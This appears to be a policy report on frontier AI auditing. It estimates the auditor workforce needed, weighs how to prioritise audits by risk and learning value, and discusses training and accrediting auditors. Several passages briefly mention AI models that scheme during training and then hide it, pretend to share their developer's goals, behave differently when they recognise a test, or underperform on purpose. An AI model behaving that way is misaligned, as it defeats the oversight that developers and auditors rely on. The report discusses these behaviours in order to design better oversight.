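A broader exercise gives a better check on the auditor time needed for AAL-1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. METR started in February and had published the results by the end of June. If 13 assessors, as many as METR named on later projects, had worked on it full-time from mid-February to the end of June, they would have spent about 1.2 auditor-years per company. The true figure was presumably lower, because METR's staff had other work in those months. That puts it within or below the published estimate of 0.75 to 1.5 auditor-years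 for AAL-1, so the estimate for a light audit looks about right.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic offers a similar check on the AAL-2 estimate. Two AAL-2 audits a year would take 5 auditor-years, and the team has six people. But it isn't known how much of their time the work takes, or whether six people are enough.

The six METR assessors are few compared with the people whose work they have to check. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that Anthropic had 119 people working full-time on safety. That would be about 20 for each METR assessor. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Anthropic said the estimate was materially too low, so the real ratio is probably higher.

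A count of auditors leaves out some of the labour in an audit. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using secure hardware that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Most of the expense lay in legal agreements, code review and coordination between the parties. The technical report has 30 authors from AVERI, Google, OpenMined, the standards group MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They can't all have worked on it full-time, but one test of a small model still drew on five organisations. The formula doesn't count the lawyers and engineers, and a developer's first audit will probably need many more of them than its fifth.

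### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and accountants

Other industries also have outsiders on site, in widely varying numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and sends in specialists for particular inspections. Two residents at each of the eleven developers would mean 22 people. However, OpenAI changes faster than a nuclear plant, and two inspectors there would not have the thousands of pages of settled rules that nuclear inspectors work from.

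Large banks have far more examiners. According to press reports in 2012, about 110 examiners from two federal regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase. The same number at each of the eleven AI developers would come to about 1,200 people. Scaling by employees gives a much smaller figure, because JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 2,400. Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had a little over 11,000 employees, so at the bank's ratio five examiners could cover all four.

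The per-company figure is more relevant, because the danger from a frontier model doesn't depend much on how many people built it. But a developer has at most a few dozen important systems to examine, far fewer than a bank's thousands of separate businesses and loan books. JPMorgan's examiners failed to prevent a loss of more than $6 billion on derivatives trades that year, so a large resident team doesn't guarantee that anyone is examining the right things.

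Financial audits fall between these two. Arthur Andersen's $25 million fee for auditing Enron would have bought 100,000 hours at an assumed average of $250 an hour. That is about 56 auditor-years, or more than 600 for eleven companies of the same complexity. Most of those hours would have come from junior staff who checked transactions against records. Frontier auditors can automate much of the equivalent work, but they have far fewer junior staff to do the rest.

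### What could multiply the number of engagements

The calculation so far assumes that one audit of each developer satisfies every jurisdiction, which may not remain true. An international statement calling for independent AI evaluations has the support of nearly 30 countries, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If California, Illinois and the EU each required their own annual AAL-2 audit of the four leading developers, the work would take 30 auditor-years each year, compared with 10 if all three accepted the same audit. Recognising one another's audits would therefore free as much capacity as hiring 20 full-time auditors, provided that the shared audit met the strictest of the three standards.

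Some auditors also want to start work much earlier. Apollo Research proposed in July that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. MINT Lab explains that a model might start to scheme against its developers partway through training, then learn to hide it before anyone tests the final version. Assessors would examine intermediate versions of the model, its training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This would help fill the gap that the Hugging Face investigation left.

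Apollo expects the work to run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release, but it would occupy auditors for as long as the training lasted. If two people spent four months on each run, and each of the four leading developers had two major runs a year, the assessments would add about 5 auditor-years. That workload is manageable, but it would be harder to find people who understand training well enough and don't already work for a developer.

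Annual totals also assume that work arrives evenly. Four incident reviews of the Hugging Face kind take only one auditor-year in total, but if all four incidents happened in the same month, 12 people would have to leave their other work. Confidentiality rules make this worse by preventing auditors from moving freely between companies. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep some spare capacity and maintain a pool of accredited outside experts for such surges. Funders may be reluctant to pay for spare capacity because it looks like waste in a quiet year.

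### Why the methods disagree, and which inputs matter most

The calculation from audit prices gives about 50 people for eleven developers. Comparisons with other industries give from 22 to well over 1,000. Much of the gap comes from the unit of comparison, as the bank example shows. Regulators' staff also monitor many small firms, whereas frontier auditors would concentrate on a few large ones.

The price-based figure is partly circular. AVERI and its collaborators estimated prices when audits were small, voluntary and mostly done by non-profits, so a headcount derived from those prices is the number of people needed to do more audits of that kind. The specialists in the study by Stein and colleagues instead imagined what a dangerous technology would require, without having to fund it. The price-based figure is probably too low for the leading developers, and the specialists' upper figures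 are probably too high for all developers.

The next table shows how much the estimate changes when one input is varied at a time. The baseline of 51 people assumes eleven developers with two audits a year and the middle of the AAL-1 range.

| Input | Range | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor-years per AAL-2 audit | 2.5 to 38 | 51–457 |
| Audits per developer each year | 1 to 6 | 26–153 |
| Number of developers | Four leaders only, to 25 | 29–100 |
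| Assurance level | All at AAL-1, to all at AAL-2 | 35–79 |
| Share of the fee spent on computing | 50 percent, to none | 26–51 |
| Share of auditors' time spent on engagements | 80 percent, to 50 percent | 45–72 |
| Cost of an auditor-year | $464,000, to $400,000 | 44–51 |

The depth of an audit affects the number of auditors needed far more than any other factor. Even if 38 auditor-years is far too many, 10 would still raise the total to 137 people. Frequency has the next largest effect, and doubling both the work per audit and the number of audits quadruples the demand. Adding a company at AAL-1 makes little difference, although people argue a good deal about which companies count as frontier developers. The seven developers at that level together need fewer people than the four at AAL-2.

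The most uncertain input would also be the easiest to measure, because auditors could state in every report how many hours they spent, on which tasks, and how much computing power they used. METR came close to this in its Hugging Face report. If other auditors did the same, a dozen reports could replace most of the guesses in the formula.

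## Which audits should come first when auditors are scarce?

There won't be enough auditors in 2027 to give every developer the audit its tier requires, so somebody has to choose between engagements based on their risk value and learning value. The risk value of an engagement is the harm it is likely to prevent at the audited company. Its learning value is what it adds to the methods, standards, access terms or trained staff that auditors can use in later audits.

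### Risk value and learning value

Risk value is the product of three numbers:

risk value = *p* × *H* × *f*

*p* is the chance that the company has a serious failing, *H* is the harm the failing would cause, and *f* is the chance that the audit leads to a fix. A fix requires the auditors to find the failing and the company to act on the finding.

*f* can matter as much as *p* and *H*, though most debate is about those two. Suppose a developer has a 50 percent chance of a serious failing, but only a 5 percent chance of fixing it because of an audit. The audit prevents 2.5 percent of the possible harm. At a safer developer, with a 20 percent chance of a failing and a 60 percent chance of a fix, the audit prevents 12 percent.

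Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubts that *f* is high anywhere now. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* also argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. But companies sometimes respond without being forced to. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, together with OpenAI's follow-up. If auditors always published both, funders could estimate *f* from a company's record.

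Using *f* to set priorities creates a bad incentive, because a developer can lower its *f*, and so get fewer audits, by ignoring its auditors. If *f* is low, a regulator should put pressure on the developer, or auditors should publish more of what they find, rather than audit the developer less.

Learning value is harder to score, but some engagements clearly have a lot of it. AVERI's pilot with Google in the summer of 2026 had almost no risk value, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model about a year old. It was useful because it tested a form of access that protected both sides' secrets. MINT Lab points out that this kind of access is becoming a legal obligation, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect the secrecy to matter most in cybersecurity tests and government evaluations. AVERI chose this kind of work deliberately, and Brundage describes the goal of its pilots as going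 "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

Staff also learn things they can't easily write down. Barnes says developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. Someone who has spent months checking one such argument will probably be quicker to find the weak point in the next.

### Why a first audit usually teaches more than a repeat

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better people can expect to do by learning it before they decide than by deciding without it. Information that couldn't change any decision has no value in this sense.

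Suppose auditors are considering a new method for checking whether a developer's monitoring software catches misbehaving AI agents. They think it has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it will save them 10 auditor-years over their later audits. If it doesn't, they will lose 12 by relying on it and then redoing the work. They would lose one auditor-year on average by adopting the method untested, so they wouldn't adopt it.

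Now suppose they can try the method in one audit, and the trial gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. After a good result, adopting the method gains them 7.8 auditor-years on average (90 percent of 10, minus 10 percent of 12). They get a good result half the time, so the trial is worth 3.9 auditor-years.

A second, equally accurate trial is worth far less, only 0.09 auditor-years. It changes the auditors' decision only if the first result was good and the second is bad, which happens 9 percent of the time. The odds are then even again, so they drop the method and avoid an average loss of one auditor-year.

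Auditors usually learn more than this from real repeat audits, because the company has changed since the last audit or they are auditing a different company. METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents in March and took part in a similar test at OpenAI in October. The second test could show whether the weaknesses found in the first were specific to Anthropic, which another test at Anthropic could not have shown.

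How much people learn from an audit also depends on what they already believe. In November, METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because he already believed that something like this was happening. METR therefore learned much more from the investigation than he did. The evidence was still valuable even if he was right, because auditors and regulators can't act on a commentator's hunch.

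The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, takes a similar view of which results to check. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes assessors who rerun mainly the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A small error could reverse the release decision for a model just below a dangerous level, while a rerun would probably not change the decision for a model far below it.

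### Three engagements and six auditor-years

An example with invented scores shows how learning value can change the choice of audits. Auditors have six auditor-years available and three possible engagements, each at a different developer. Each point represents the same amount of harm prevented, whether now (risk value) or through later audits (learning value).

| Engagement | Risk value | Learning value | Auditor-years | Risk value per auditor-year | Both values per auditor-year |
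|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat audit of a leader | 12 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| First deeper audit of another leader | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| First audit of a smaller developer | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The two leaders have the same risk value for different reasons. Suppose a failing at either would cause 100 points of harm. The leader due for a repeat audit has already fixed its obvious problems and usually listens to its auditors, so it has a 20 percent chance of having a failing and a 60 percent chance of fixing one. At the other leader, these chances are 30 and 40 percent. The smaller developer has a 50 percent chance of having a failing and a 20 percent chance of fixing one, but the failing would cause only 40 points of harm.

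The repeat audit and the audit of the smaller developer tie for first when ranked on risk value alone, and the deeper audit comes last. Adding learning value puts the audit of the smaller developer first and the deeper audit second, narrowly ahead of the repeat audit.

The two leaders together would take eight auditor-years, which is more than the six available. The repeat audit and the smaller developer would take four and score 20 points in total, while the deeper audit and the smaller developer would take all six and score 29. The second pair is therefore better, unless the auditors could use the two years left over from the first pair for other work worth more than nine points. Both pairs have a risk value of 16, so the auditors give up no immediate protection by choosing the pair from which they learn more.

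These results depend heavily on the scores.

| Change | Order by value per auditor-year | Best choice within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smaller developer, deeper audit, repeat | Deeper audit and smaller developer |
| Deeper audit's learning value falls from 10 to 9 | Smaller developer, repeat, deeper audit | The same |
| Chance of a fix after the deeper audit halves | Smaller developer, repeat, deeper audit | The same |
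| Smaller developer takes two auditor-years | Deeper audit, repeat, smaller developer | Deeper audit alone |
| Deeper audit takes six auditor-years | Smaller developer, repeat, deeper audit | Deeper audit alone |
| Deeper audit takes seven auditor-years | Smaller developer, repeat, deeper audit | Repeat and smaller developer |
| Chance of a failing at the repeat company doubles to 40 percent | Repeat, smaller developer, deeper audit | Repeat and smaller developer |

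The ranking is only approximate, because a one-point change in learning value reverses the order of the top two audits. The best pair is less sensitive to that score, but it would no longer be the best if either audit took an extra auditor-year. Overruns like this are likely. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and needed six. Auditors would probably gain more from better estimates of how long audits take than from debating learning scores.

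No one can reliably tell a 20 percent chance of a serious failing from a 40 percent chance, but the scores are good enough to rule out an audit that would prevent little harm and teach little. When two audits score about the same, auditors could reasonably draw lots or choose the company that has gone longest without one.

### How METR, Apollo and the UK institute choose their work

The most explicit selection rule comes from the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute. When it published the rule in February 2024, it had about two dozen researchers and admitted that it couldn't evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute, and how accessible they would be. These estimates are rough stand-ins for *p* and *H*, and the institute planned to replace them with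 better ones in time.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, limited itself to risks that were both significant and plausible, and to fields where it or its partners had expertise. By its own account, it evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. From the beginning, the institute also aimed to learn from its work so that AI progress wouldn't catch the UK off guard. But it keeps its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming the tests, so other auditors learn less from its work.

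METR mostly selects its work by type of harm. It says it studies whether AI companies are heading towards a loss of control over their most capable agents. It has also long put learning ahead of coverage. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits, done under confidentiality agreements to help develop tests that governments, companies or other auditors could use. METR has since done more routine work as well, including, according to Anthropic, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

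Apollo Research began with a similarly narrow focus on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo explains why it recently began working inside AI companies. It argues that tests of a finished model come too late for the most severe risks, which may arise while the developer is using the model internally. These tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

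Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes choosing specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four: that training didn't reward models for subverting the company, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz reports that the team has six people for four months, or two auditor-years if they work full-time. Such specific claims limit the scope of the work, and other auditors could test the same four at another developer.

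METR and Apollo each have good reasons for their focus, but together they could leave gaps. If both examine loss of control at OpenAI, the second audit reduces risk less than it would have alone, because the first may already have found the main failings. Perhaps nobody is checking how easily a thief could copy the weights. A shared list of planned audits would let each organisation take the others' plans into account, although confidentiality agreements would make it hard to maintain.

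### How regulators target financial audits and drug plants

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the Enron scandal, inspects accounting firms by re-examining some of their audits. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most of the others at least once every three years. It mostly picks audits that look risky, such as those of clients with complicated accounts, but picks some at random.

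Random selection makes it harder for a firm to predict which of its audits inspectors will examine. It also lets inspectors check their own judgement of risk. Suppose they find serious faults in 12 of 40 audits that they chose for risk, and in one of 10 that they chose at random. The 30 percent rate in the first group doesn't measure how common faults are across the firm, because those audits were chosen for risk. The random sample suggests a rate of about 10 percent, though a sample of 10 is too small for much confidence. If the random sample had shown a higher fault rate than the first group, the inspectors would have had to rethink how they judge risk.

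There are only eleven developers, so choosing among them at random would be of little use. Random selection would work better within each company, where auditors could sample releases, training runs or weeks of agent logs. They would then find some problems that neither they nor the company had thought to look for.

Until 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to inspect domestic drug plants every two years. A law passed that year replaced the fixed interval with a schedule based on risk. The FDA now considers a plant's record, the danger of its products, how many patients they reach, any recalls, and the time since the last inspection. Including the time since the last inspection is worth copying for AI, because a developer's priority would rise with each month without an audit, and even a company with a low risk score would eventually reach the top of the list.

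Even a good scoring system doesn't help where inspectors can't go. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the FDA might never have inspected about a third of the foreign drug plants on its list. The six Chinese AI developers could easily go unaudited too, despite high scores.

### What distorts the choice

Auditors who depend on fees will favour work that a developer wants to buy, and repeat audits are the easiest to sell because the contract is ready, the staff know the systems, and the company has some idea of what the auditors will find. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor can come to rely too heavily on regular contracts from one company. In the example above, such an auditor might choose the repeat audit despite learning almost nothing from it.

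Donations avoid this problem, and METR refuses money given by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. However, many donors who support AI audits worry mainly about catastrophe. According to Broadband Breakfast, the September paper that Bogen co-wrote notes that industry proposals have a similar focus and may overlook harms to civil rights. If donors and companies both prefer to study disasters, everyday harms will get few audits, even where the audits would be cheap and the fixes easy.

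Access probably distorts the choice of audits more than money does at present. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that companies have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. METR's recent assessments, for example, left out xAI and all six Chinese developers. A company that invites auditors in probably has less to hide than one that refuses, so the chance of a serious failing may be highest at the companies that refuse. But the companies that volunteer include the leading developers, whose failings could do the most harm, so auditors aren't necessarily wasting their time on them.

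Auditors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. An auditor who gets fewer warnings will spend more time on the risks that management has already written down.

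Fear of lawsuits could keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems, although there is little public evidence that it has yet. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims might sue the auditor who had approved its safeguards. US courts have often been reluctant to let people sue accountants for financial losses if they weren't the accountants' clients, but they have sometimes let injured people sue organisations that tested a product carelessly. AI audits of biological or cyber risks could resemble product testing more than accounting. A 1-in-200 chance of a $100 million judgment is an expected loss of $500,000, half the likely price of an AAL-2 audit. A small non-profit might decline that work and audit a safer system instead.

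Publication limits mainly reduce learning value. Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the upper two have roughly the same freedom as METR. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

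METR accepted tighter terms when it assessed four developers earlier in the year. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR released. Mowshowitz complains that the redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. That analysis could have helped outsiders judge how fast AI research might speed up at other companies.

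In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. She also argues that people can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. If she is right, people learn much less from a secret audit, because outsiders can't criticise the method or build on it. The auditors still gain experience, which they can use to negotiate better terms elsewhere. Auditors choosing between two otherwise similar engagements should prefer the one they can publish.

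### Safe harbours and assigned auditors

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practice. Brundage has in mind auditors who find things that companies would rather not hear about.

Protecting such auditors from the developer itself is fairly uncontroversial. It would help uninvited testers most, because invited auditors already have a contract that permits their work. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an outsider who tests a public model can lose their account or face a legal threat. A safe harbour would at least let auditors run light tests on the models of developers that refuse to cooperate, though they still couldn't see the company's logs or interview its staff.

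Protecting auditors from claims by the victims of a disaster is much harder to justify. Victims would lose a source of compensation, and auditors would have less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to avoid a "liability gap". One way would be to shield careful auditors from claims over honest mistakes, leave the developer fully liable, and give no protection to auditors who were reckless or dishonest. But judges would have to decide whether an auditor had followed best practice, and Cotra's objection applies here too, because frontier auditors have few settled practices to follow.

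A more dangerous proposal would give developers partial protection from liability if a government-licensed verifier certifies them. Scholl criticises this plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* and compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could take their business to a competitor if an agency was too strict. Any penalties came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

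Scholl's comparison is persuasive. The plan would also distort the choice of audits, because developers would want certificates for the products most likely to get them sued. An internal model with no customers might get no audit, even if it had access to the company's own code. The threat of losing a licence would restrain verifiers only if the government was willing to revoke one. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, and there are even fewer frontier AI auditors.

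Having a regulator assign audits would address the developers' influence more directly. A public body would decide which audit each developer gets and who carries it out. It could send auditors to a company that hadn't invited them, if the law gave them a right of access. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body would have to do good work to be reappointed.

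The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and others, cited by Stein and colleagues, on pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

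With so few frontier auditors, random assignment would sometimes give a company a team that couldn't understand its systems. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing at random only among teams with the right skills and no conflict of interest, though sometimes only one team might qualify. Stein and colleagues also warn that public tendering is inflexible, which would be a serious drawback when an incident must be reviewed within days.

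Politicians could also pressure the regulator to send auditors to a company they disliked, or to leave a favoured one alone. This would be harder to hide if the regulator published its selection criteria and explained any departure from them afterwards. No American or European regulator could assign an auditor to a Chinese developer that had no business in its territory. Despite these objections, assignment is a better remedy than a broad safe harbour, because assignment combined with a right of access gives auditors access to dangerous systems, whereas a safe harbour only makes them more willing to examine such systems.

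### Does favouring learning leave known dangers unchecked?

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. Koivula and Tlaie recount that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. Local businessmen then founded an inspection association, which began Germany's TÜV testing organisations. The brewery had needed a known check, and an inspector looking for new kinds of boiler failure would not have been much help.

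Many AI auditors are researchers, so they may be especially tempted by novel work. They might prefer inventing a test for scheming to repeating a check that a company still restricts who can copy its model weights. They could then cite the learning value of new audits to justify skipping routine ones.

Regular rescoring would limit the damage. In the example, skipping the repeat audit is the right choice while the leader's chance of a serious failing is 20 percent. If that chance rose by five percentage points in each quarter without an audit, it would reach 35 percent after nine months, and the pair of audits containing the repeat would be as valuable as the pair without it. By then the deeper audit would no longer be the first of its kind, so its learning value would have fallen and the repeat would be the better choice. Rescoring helps only if somebody raises the score of a company that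 auditors have neglected.

A firmer safeguard is to reserve part of auditors' time for known dangers. For instance, a quarter of their time could go to audits chosen mainly for learning, and the rest to those with the highest risk value. If there were the equivalent of 25 to 80 full-time auditors, the quarter for learning would be about six to 20 people, enough for one to four audits a year the size of the deeper one in the example. The share for learning is a matter of judgement, but it should be higher now, while methods are poor and many future audits can benefit from better ones, and should fall as the methods settle.

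Some routine checks don't need the scarcest auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audit teams made up of employees, outsiders or both. A mixed team could repeat established checks every month while independent auditors retested a random sample. The independent auditors would need to control the sample and the final conclusion, or the company would be checking its own work.

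A team that justifies its request for auditors by what the audit will teach should have to name something a later audit will use, such as a test, a contract or a newly trained lead auditor, and publish as much of it as security allows. If nobody has used it a year later, the team's next request should get a lower learning score.

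## How can the number of qualified auditors be increased?

No other industry can supply fully trained frontier AI auditors, because no other industry needs the same mix of skills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Hardly anyone has all of this expertise, so the practical aim is to build teams of people who are each strong in one area and know enough about the others to work together.

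### Who already has some of the skills?

The table lists the main occupations to recruit from. The last column is a rough guess at how long an experienced person would need under supervision before they could do a substantial part of an audit. Nobody appears to have measured this.

| Occupation | What they bring | What they lack | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation researchers | Drawing out a model's abilities; noticing when it underperforms on purpose | Sampling records, keeping working papers, writing a formal conclusion | 3–6 months |
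| Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission | Finding ways to steal model weights or data | How developers train and run models; attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data | 3–6 months |
| Information-security auditors | Checking access records and controls against a standard | Model testing; judging controls where no settled standard exists | 6–12 months |
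| Financial auditors | Sampling, detecting fraud, signing opinions | Nearly all the technical knowledge | 6–12 months for governance work; years for model testing |
| Biosecurity specialists | Judging whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen | Designing model tests; audit method | 2–4 months for a narrow role |
| Safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power | Safety cases; tracing accidents to several small failures | Experience with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully specify | 6–12 months |

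These times are short by professional standards. The main certificate for information-systems auditors, CISA, normally requires five years of relevant work, although education can replace up to three of those years. The guesses in the table are lower because each person would work only on the part of the audit closest to their old job. None would be ready to lead an audit of a whole company.

Financial auditors are by far the largest group, but they would relieve the shortage least if most of the work is model testing, as the specialists surveyed by Stein and colleagues expected. Penetration testers are more useful than most discussions of AI auditing suggest. Brundage and colleagues point out that security testing already has an established market, so a lead auditor can buy it from outside firms. The lead auditor must then make sure that nothing is left untested between the ordinary security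 tests and the AI-specific ones.

Auditors could also be recruited from the existing AI assurance industry. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 UK government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, including 84 specialists, with over 12,500 employees in total. That is a large pool, but job titles are a poor guide to experience. The same paper cites a 2022 survey in which only 37 percent of people who called themselves algorithm-audit practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

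### Fellowships, universities and secondments

Research fellowships bring in the most newcomers. They were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 AI safety fellows in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers, says that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organisation in the field. These shares may be lower for other programmes, because MATS is prestigious and can choose strong candidates. The 80 percent figure also covers all AI safety work, of which auditing is a small part.

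MATS now has a stream on auditing, with Brundage and Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, as mentors. The sample projects in MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* include standards for access and conflicts of interest, the design of an oversight body for auditors, and a regular report on audit organisations and credentials. The mentors want fellows who can write well and organise a complicated subject. They also list experience with machine learning or with audits in another field, such as finance or clinical trials.

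This stream will mostly train people to design an audit system. That is useful because auditors lack agreed standards, but a fellow could finish the stream without examining a developer's records. Each fellow gets one or two hours of individual mentoring a week, which is enough to guide a research project but not to teach someone how to run an audit.

Training auditors at universities takes longer. A student who starts a one-year master's degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2028 and could do a substantial part of an audit in 2029, after a year of supervised work. Shorter courses for people who already have technical degrees would help sooner. Paskov also teaches on one such course, the International Programme on AI Evaluation.

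Brundage and colleagues see more promise in supplementary training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the extra income. If 100 academics each audited one day a week, they would supply 20 auditor-years a year, close to the low estimate of the whole field's current capacity.

However, a part-time auditor needs almost as much vetting and preparation as a full-time one. Academics' careers also depend on publishing, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from writing about their most interesting findings. Many doctoral students hope to work for a frontier developer, so a long cooling-off period could keep them from taking the job they were studying for. Without one, a student could audit Anthropic in the spring and apply there in the autumn. Professors whose laboratories take money from developers have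 a similar conflict of interest.

Secondments, in which someone works at another organisation for a few months and then returns to their job, can be arranged much faster. An accounting firm could send an auditor to METR to learn model testing, and METR could send a tester to the firm to learn how to document evidence. But METR has few people to spare and the accounting firms have many, so more people would probably move to METR than from it. There seem to be no public figures for how many people go on such secondments.

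Former employees of developers need the least technical training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question, under a lead auditor without ties to the developer.

Every route ends in supervised work on a real audit, because a course can't teach someone to recognize a misleading answer from an engineer. Developers' consent may limit the number of trainees as much as supervisors' time does. Each trainee who sees confidential material could leak it, so developers have a reason to admit only the people an audit needs. Auditors could ask for trainee places when they negotiate a contract. They could also hold practice audits on open-weight models, with invented company records and planted faults, where trainees would make their first mistakes without seeing any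 developer's secrets.

### Accreditation without shutting people out

Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program. Its foundation tier would certify that a person understands AI systems, audit method and professional ethics. The person could then earn specialist endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, information security, cybersecurity, biosecurity or control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer). Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their accredited staff and their quality management. Governments buying AI services might require this accreditation before they accept an audit.

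Separate endorsements suit this field better than one difficult examination, which only the few people who know a little of everything would pass. A biologist could pass the foundation tier and the biosecurity endorsement without learning to attack a computer network. A lead auditor could also use the endorsements to see which skills a team still lacked.

A role has to be defined before people can be trained for it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents about auditing AI systems made of several components, found that more than half specified no explicit role for an auditor. It contrasts this with US aviation, where outside auditors must complete training in AS9100, the aerospace industry's standard for quality management. Without an agreed standard like this to teach, trainers in frontier AI would have to start with subjects that change slowly, such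 as sampling, evidence and independence, and give the technical endorsements an early expiry date.

Credentials could easily exclude the people who are best at the work. Hardly any of today's specialists would meet a five-year experience rule like CISA's, since METR and Apollo are only about five years old or younger. A degree requirement would exclude self-taught security researchers, and high fees would favour employees of large firms. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, so they can learn and contribute before they qualify. This helps as long as the limits depend on responsibility rather than difficulty. An unaccredited expert should be able to do the hardest test in the audit if an accredited auditor checks the work and signs the conclusion.

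Credentials can also be too easy to get. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) noted that two professional associations had already launched certificates with some AI audit training. They expected more to follow, and warned that organisations competing to sell certificates might lower the standard to make them cheaper and quicker to get. They proposed a legal minimum for training and credentials.

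A practical examination would partly address both problems. Candidates could spend a week auditing an invented company, and examiners would count how many of the planted faults they found and how many false alarms they raised. People who had learned the work without a degree could pass such an examination, but memorising a syllabus probably wouldn't be enough. Examiners would have to write new cases often, which would take time from senior auditors, who are already in high demand.

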